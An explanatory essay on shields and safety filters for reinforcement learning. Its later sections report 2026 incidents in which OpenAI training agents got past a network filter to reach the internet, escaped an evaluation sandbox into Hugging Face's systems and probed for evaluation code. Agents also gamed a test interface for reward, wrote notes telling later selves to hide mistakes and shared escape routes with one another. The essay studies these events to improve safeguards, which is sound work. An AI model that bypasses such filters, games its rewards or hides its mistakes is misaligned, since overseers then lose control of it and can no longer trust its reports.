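Robust shielding needs a simulator in which the designers can try dangerous actions safely. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that must collect its own data. They assume the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates of these probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%.

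At the start of training there are no data, so a cautious shield rates almost every action as dangerous. It cannot distinguish a known danger from an action the agent has not tried enough. An agent that always obeyed the shield might never collect the data to show that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including forbidden ones, on 5% of steps, which is about five unshielded actions in a 100-step episode. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had an acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones.

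The environments had between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers ran each configuration 100 times. Two environments are especially relevant because taking risks earned more reward. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that offers a higher reward but may lead it into an unsafe state. In Gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Unshielded agents received a large penalty for violations, yet their final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of Crossroads episodes and 99.2% of Gravity episodes.

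With the adaptive shield, these figures fell to zero and about 4%. In Gravity, the average reward also fell, from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the average reward was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe, so much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the environment. These experiments are some of the best evidence that a shield can restrain an agent that earns more reward by taking risks.

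The result depended heavily on how many steps ahead the shield looked.

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes, Crossroads | Unsafe episodes, Gravity | Reward, Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In Crossroads, a shield looking 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. If the risk had been spread evenly along the 100-step road, a shield looking only 12 steps ahead would have detected a risk of about 6%, above its 5% limit. Most of the harm therefore probably comes late on the road, and the agent has already chosen its road by the time the shield can detect it.

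More caution did not always make the agent safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent visited high-reward states more often and so collected more data there. The shield's ranges for those states narrowed, which made the states look safer than less familiar ones, and the shield kept the agent on a mediocre route. The reward influenced the shield through the data, even though the shield never received the reward as an input.

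Frequent updates did not reliably help either. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes was higher in the aircraft task (12.9% versus 7.0%) but lower in Gravity (zero versus 8.2%). The default method of estimating the ranges also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. An adaptive shield is therefore useful where some violations are tolerable, but it does not guarantee safety for every policy, as a shield built in advance can.

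### Training freely under a perfect filter

Shields in these experiments often reduce the agent's reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not lower long-run reward below that of the best safe policy.

The proof starts from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes are in this set. In the platform example, the set contains the inner lane and the end of the platform, but not the outer lane, because even the safest move from there can lead to a fall.

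A perfect filter outputs a safe action whatever the agent proposes, and it leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe.

The theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never fails during training, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges under the filter.
3. A policy that is within *ε* of the best possible reward under the filter is also within *ε* of the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on.

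The first part follows almost directly from the definition of a perfect filter. The second holds because the environment and the filter together form another fixed environment, in which the agent can learn without knowing about the filter. The third holds because the filter leaves every safe policy and its reward unchanged, so it removes no safe way of earning more. The result concerns the end of learning and does not limit how long learning takes.

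The driving agents that failed when their guardian was removed do not contradict the theorem, because it requires the filter to stay on. The earlier blockers violate its conditions in other ways. The Road Runner blocker let the bird die, which a perfect filter would never do. The blockers in Island Navigation allowed dangerous moves and stopped safe ones. Retraining a blocker, or updating a shield as Brorholt and colleagues do, breaks the assumption that the filter stays fixed.

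The theorem also assumes that a safe set exists and that every episode starts inside it. If every action has even a tiny chance of causing failure, the set is empty and the theorem does not apply. It therefore suits machines whose disturbances have a known maximum size better than settings where anything can happen with some small probability.

The researchers tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting anything. One relied on a learned estimate of whether the car was safe, much like a safety critic. The other used a simulator to check that the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a full stop, after the proposed action. The simulator check prevented every violation in five runs of each task. The learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

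Both filters used the same kind of learned fallback policy, so the simulated check probably explains their different results. But the check presumably used the same simulator the car was driving in. A real car's filter would have to use a less exact model.

### Gaps between the model and the world

A shield that calculates correctly can still miss a danger if its model does not match the world, for example because the model leaves out a possible outcome. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. When they do not know which outcomes can occur, they assume that every real one has at least a known minimum probability. If the platform is slippery once in ten million steps and the designers assumed a minimum of one in 10,000, the shield may not account for the danger at all.

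The list of unsafe states can also be incomplete. Suppose a Road Runner shield prevents contact with the Coyote, but its designers forgot about trucks. The agent could still repeat part of Level 1 for points by getting killed by a truck. The shield would allow this, and its log would contain no sign of a problem.

A shield also needs correct information about the agent's state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. The function drops details that the user considers irrelevant to safety and may round continuous measurements. If a sensor fault makes the function return the inner lane when the robot is on the edge strip, the shield applies the wrong row of the table. Pranger and Könighofer avoid this problem in their gridworlds by generating the model automatically from the environment, but most real environments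 have no description from which a model could be generated.

An agent can exploit any of these gaps under the same conditions as a classifier's blind spot.

### How much an imperfect model can mislead

Better models make these gaps smaller, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that small errors still cause some wrong rankings of policies. Let *J*_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π according to model *T*. Two models *T* and *T′* are exploitable if there are two policies for which

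*J*_T(π) > *J*_T(π′) and *J*_T′(π′) > *J*_T′(π)

A different policy scores higher in each model. If *T* is the real environment and *T′* is a learned model, an agent that improves its score in the model may do worse in reality.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning a policy and all those sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its value under each model. If those directions differ, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other.

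Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does not avoid it in general either.

If the reward is one point for every step without a catastrophe, the theorem implies that an imperfect model will usually rate some policy as safer than another that is less dangerous. But a shield only needs to keep the risk of policies below the limit, not rank them correctly. If the limit is 1%, rating a policy with a 0.3% risk as safer than one with a 0.2% risk does no harm. The researchers acknowledge that small, rare ranking errors are unlikely to matter for safety.

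They therefore also study larger errors. A pair of models is *ε*-exploitable if the models rank two policies in opposite orders and the policies' total rewards differ by more than *ε* under each model. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a pair cannot be *ε*-exploitable if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), is no longer than the "safe horizon".

*H* = [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)] / 2

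Here *δ* is the largest difference between the two models' outcome probabilities for any action in any state, measured by total variation distance. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.001, the safe horizon is about 11 steps. Reducing *δ* to 0.000001 extends it to about 317 steps, so making the model a thousand times as accurate makes the horizon only about 30 times as long.

For a shield, a simpler bound is more useful. Under any one policy, the chance of failure within *T* steps can differ between the two models by at most *Tδ*. If *δ* is one in a million and the run lasts 10,000 steps, the model's estimate of that chance can be off by at most one percentage point. This limit holds even for an agent that seeks out the model's errors.

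This is an advantage over an ordinary classifier, whose miss rate can grow a millionfold as the agent changes. But *δ* is a maximum over every state and action, so the bound requires the same kind of assurance in every state as the driving guardian does. If the model omits one important outcome in a single state, *δ* can be close to 1.

### From gridworlds to robots

Computing a shield exactly is practical only for fairly small models. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state, which restricts it to small state spaces, and they regard writing the model as the main remaining obstacle. For continuous systems, the comparable exact calculation does not scale beyond six dimensions. Learning the probabilities also takes a lot of data, since 20,000 samples of each of four actions in 2,000 states add up to 160 million.

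A shield can be much smaller than its task because it needs only the features that affect safety. A Road Runner shield might use only the positions and movements of the bird and the things that can kill it. It would assess the top right corner like any other position, without needing a person to label a death there. Such a shield would probably have prevented the corner death, provided its model predicted the Coyote's movements correctly and the program read the positions reliably.

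In larger systems, developers usually have to learn an approximate filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes one for a four-legged robot with 62 observed quantities and 12 controls. In simulated games against another robot, the robot completed about 90% of games without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Against a person, it did so in eight of ten trials when attacking and nine of ten when defending. The paper proves a result for perfect filters, but guarantees for imperfect ones are still an open question.

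The robots in those simulations did not appear to exploit their filter. In one version of the game, policies trained with the filter avoided violations in 87.9% of games, compared with 69% to 77% for policies that received the same filter only after training. However, a violation lost the game immediately, so the robots had no incentive to exploit the filter.

Shields are therefore most useful for systems such as a robot in a fenced-off area, where designers can describe the hazards and measure how the machine moves. There, a well-built shield is much safer to rely on than a held-out accuracy figure. In a system such as a power grid, where nobody can list all the catastrophes, designers cannot mark every unsafe state and so cannot compute a shield that covers them all.

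## Language-model agents and the filters around their training in 2026

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning to search for information and to write and run code. Nobody can list everything such an agent might do on a computer network, so developers cannot compute a shield for it. They rely instead on network filters and learned monitors. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got past one of these filters and reached the internet. The published details suggest that it worked out how during a single task. In an earlier OpenAI training run, reward appears to have strengthened the agents' habit of testing their limits, which is closer to what happened in Road Runner.

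### The run OpenAI stopped

The filter was meant to restrict the agent to a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The fullest account available is Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a syndicated news story that quotes OpenAI's incident report. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

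On 20 September, the agent was looking for information about a person who had published a blog post. Its search tool returned unrelated results, and other ways of searching failed. The agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark's data. When that was inconclusive, it began testing its network access. The filter blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent then found a gap in the filter and sent the chatbot a test question. After receiving the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues and four asked for other ways to get onto the web.

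The filter is a blocker because it checks what the agent tries to do and refuses forbidden requests, so each question that got through to the chatbot was a miss. The agent was only asking for help, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

### How OpenAI noticed

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the event within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The failure left staff unsure whether to stop the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

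OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. After a serious alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered the September alert, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

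Detection was still much faster than it had been. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* covers six earlier incidents at OpenAI. The company took ten days to discover one from May and 22 days to discover another from July.

A monitor that acts after a blocker has let an unsafe action through cannot undo the action, but it can keep training from reinforcing it. The learning algorithm strengthens a behaviour only when it updates the policy on an episode that contains it, so staff can prevent this by stopping the run and discarding the episode before the update. The published accounts do not include the number of updates that took place before the September run stopped.

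OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". It added blocking controls at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access.

### Learned over many updates or found in one episode

An agent may learn to use a gap over many updates because training rewards it for doing so, as in Road Runner. A capable agent may also find a gap within a single episode by trying something, reading the result and reasoning about what to try next. The model does not change during the episode, but each result becomes part of the text it reads before its next action, so the agent can use what it has discovered.

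A fixed miss rate doesn't describe either case. Suppose tests had shown that a filter misses one forbidden request in a thousand. If that chance applied to every request, the probability of 19 misses in a row would be one in 10^57. The September agent got 19 questions through because, once the first had worked, it could use the same gap again. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T* requires the same conditional chance of a miss at every step, but here a miss went from very unlikely to nearly certain during one task.

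If agents find gaps only by reasoning, counting episodes instead of requests may correct the estimate. Suppose an agent finds a gap in one episode out of 10,000, and training does not change that rate. A run of a million episodes would then contain about 100 such episodes, spread evenly. If training rewards using the gap, the run will contain more of these episodes, and most will come late.

Even so, a rising rate does not by itself show that reward is responsible. Training makes agents generally more capable, so they may find more gaps without ever being rewarded for finding one. Agents can also share the gaps they find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in separate tasks that left messages for one another in a shared system and exchanged ways of getting internet access. One agent's discovery could therefore spread through a run without any update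 to the model.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can run each of them on the same tasks.

| Evidence | If reward taught the agent to use the gap | If the agent found it by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the gap across checkpoints | Rises after the first rewarded successes | Changes only with general ability |
| Reward in episodes that use the gap | Higher than in other attempts at the same task | Could be higher or lower |
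| Behaviour in a new episode | Goes to the gap early | Tries other things and tests the gap first |

The comparison has to start from a clean system, with no messages left by earlier agents. If an early checkpoint uses the gap in 1% of runs and a later one in 5%, 300 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The published accounts of the September incident don't report rates across checkpoints, how much reward the agent received in that episode, or whether the chatbot's answers helped. OpenAI may well be able to work this out, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company is going through petabytes of agent activity logs.

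The agent seems to have found the gap during the episode, since it tried several other approaches first and then tested the gap with a question whose answer it presumably knew. An agent that had already earned reward through this gap would probably have used it sooner. And if OpenAI is right that the reward signal penalised the behaviour, training was discouraging the agent from using the gap.

As in Road Runner, a penalty deters the agent only if the program that assigns it catches the behaviour often enough. OpenAI's quoted statement gives neither the size of the penalty nor the share of cases caught, so the second detail does not show that the penalty deters the agent.

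The agent most likely found the gap by reasoning. Earlier training may also have helped by rewarding the agent for continuing to probe when a task went badly, even if this particular gap was new to it. This explanation would differ from the Atari case, in which the agent learned to return to one particular gap because doing so earned reward.

OpenAI has published some evidence of the kind needed, but about other behaviour. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* four days before the September incident, along with the six reports that Mediafax covers. In one report, models wrote summaries of their work so far that included instructions to their later selves to hide mistakes. OpenAI found this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training one model and 0.27% while training another. In another report, on models that inserted unrelated instructions into their summaries,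 OpenAI saw no obvious reward advantage. Similar figures for successive checkpoints of the September model would do much to settle the question. OpenAI cautions that the six cases do not measure how common such behaviour is.

### An earlier run that reinforced probing

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had helped produce the model mainly responsible. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI writes that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced", which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July.

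The same investigation found an agent that had to recreate a software package. It obtained the original through a flaw in the testing interface, submitted a copy and received a high reward. In the worked example's terms, *D* was positive for that agent.

This is the closest public parallel to Road Runner in a current system, because the behaviour became more common during training and training then rewarded it. But the behaviour was a broad habit, and OpenAI has not shown that agents learned to return to one particular gap. OpenAI's wording also suggests that the behaviour was becoming more common before training reinforced it, so something else may have started the increase. One possible cause is messages between agents, since unauthorised communication also rose during a run that contributed to the same model.

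The July break-in happened during an evaluation, which measures a model and does not normally train it. The agents gained nothing from it even in the test. Most already had the correct answer, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, these agents pursued an incentive that was not present. Unlike the Road Runner agent, which could respond only to points it had received, a language model can act on a reward it merely expects, so removing the reward for exploiting a gap may not be enough to stop the model from trying.

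The agents were also much more likely to go beyond their task when it was very hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. The September agent turned to the network only after ordinary searching had failed. This fits Prime Intellect's finding that exploitation takes over sooner when the intended task gives little reward. Tests that use tasks the agent can solve may therefore produce very few serious attempts to get past a filter.

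OpenAI later found that how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. An attempt rate measured in ChatGPT could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the same model in a training environment.

### Agents as testers of the filter

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. It had kept some outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes its finding that "almost every one of these services" had vulnerabilities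 that gave the agents limited internet access. The agents found no route that was both trivial to exploit and able to hide their activity from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. This policy still depends on the filters that enforce it, since the September agent was already supposed to be offline.

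These tests resemble the one with the catastrophe-loving agent in Pong, except that the OpenAI agents were certainly still trying to get through while the blocker was on. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from 29 September in which OpenAI recommends repeating such tests with checkpoints from the training run itself. This is a good way to keep the measured miss rate up to date, because it tests the filter against something close to the agent's current policy. It should help with both kinds of gap if the testers try as hard as an agent stuck on an impossible task.

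The guidelines also tell developers not to reward exploits, which addresses only the gaps that agents learn to exploit through reward. Because training a language model against a learned monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, the guidelines tell developers to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.
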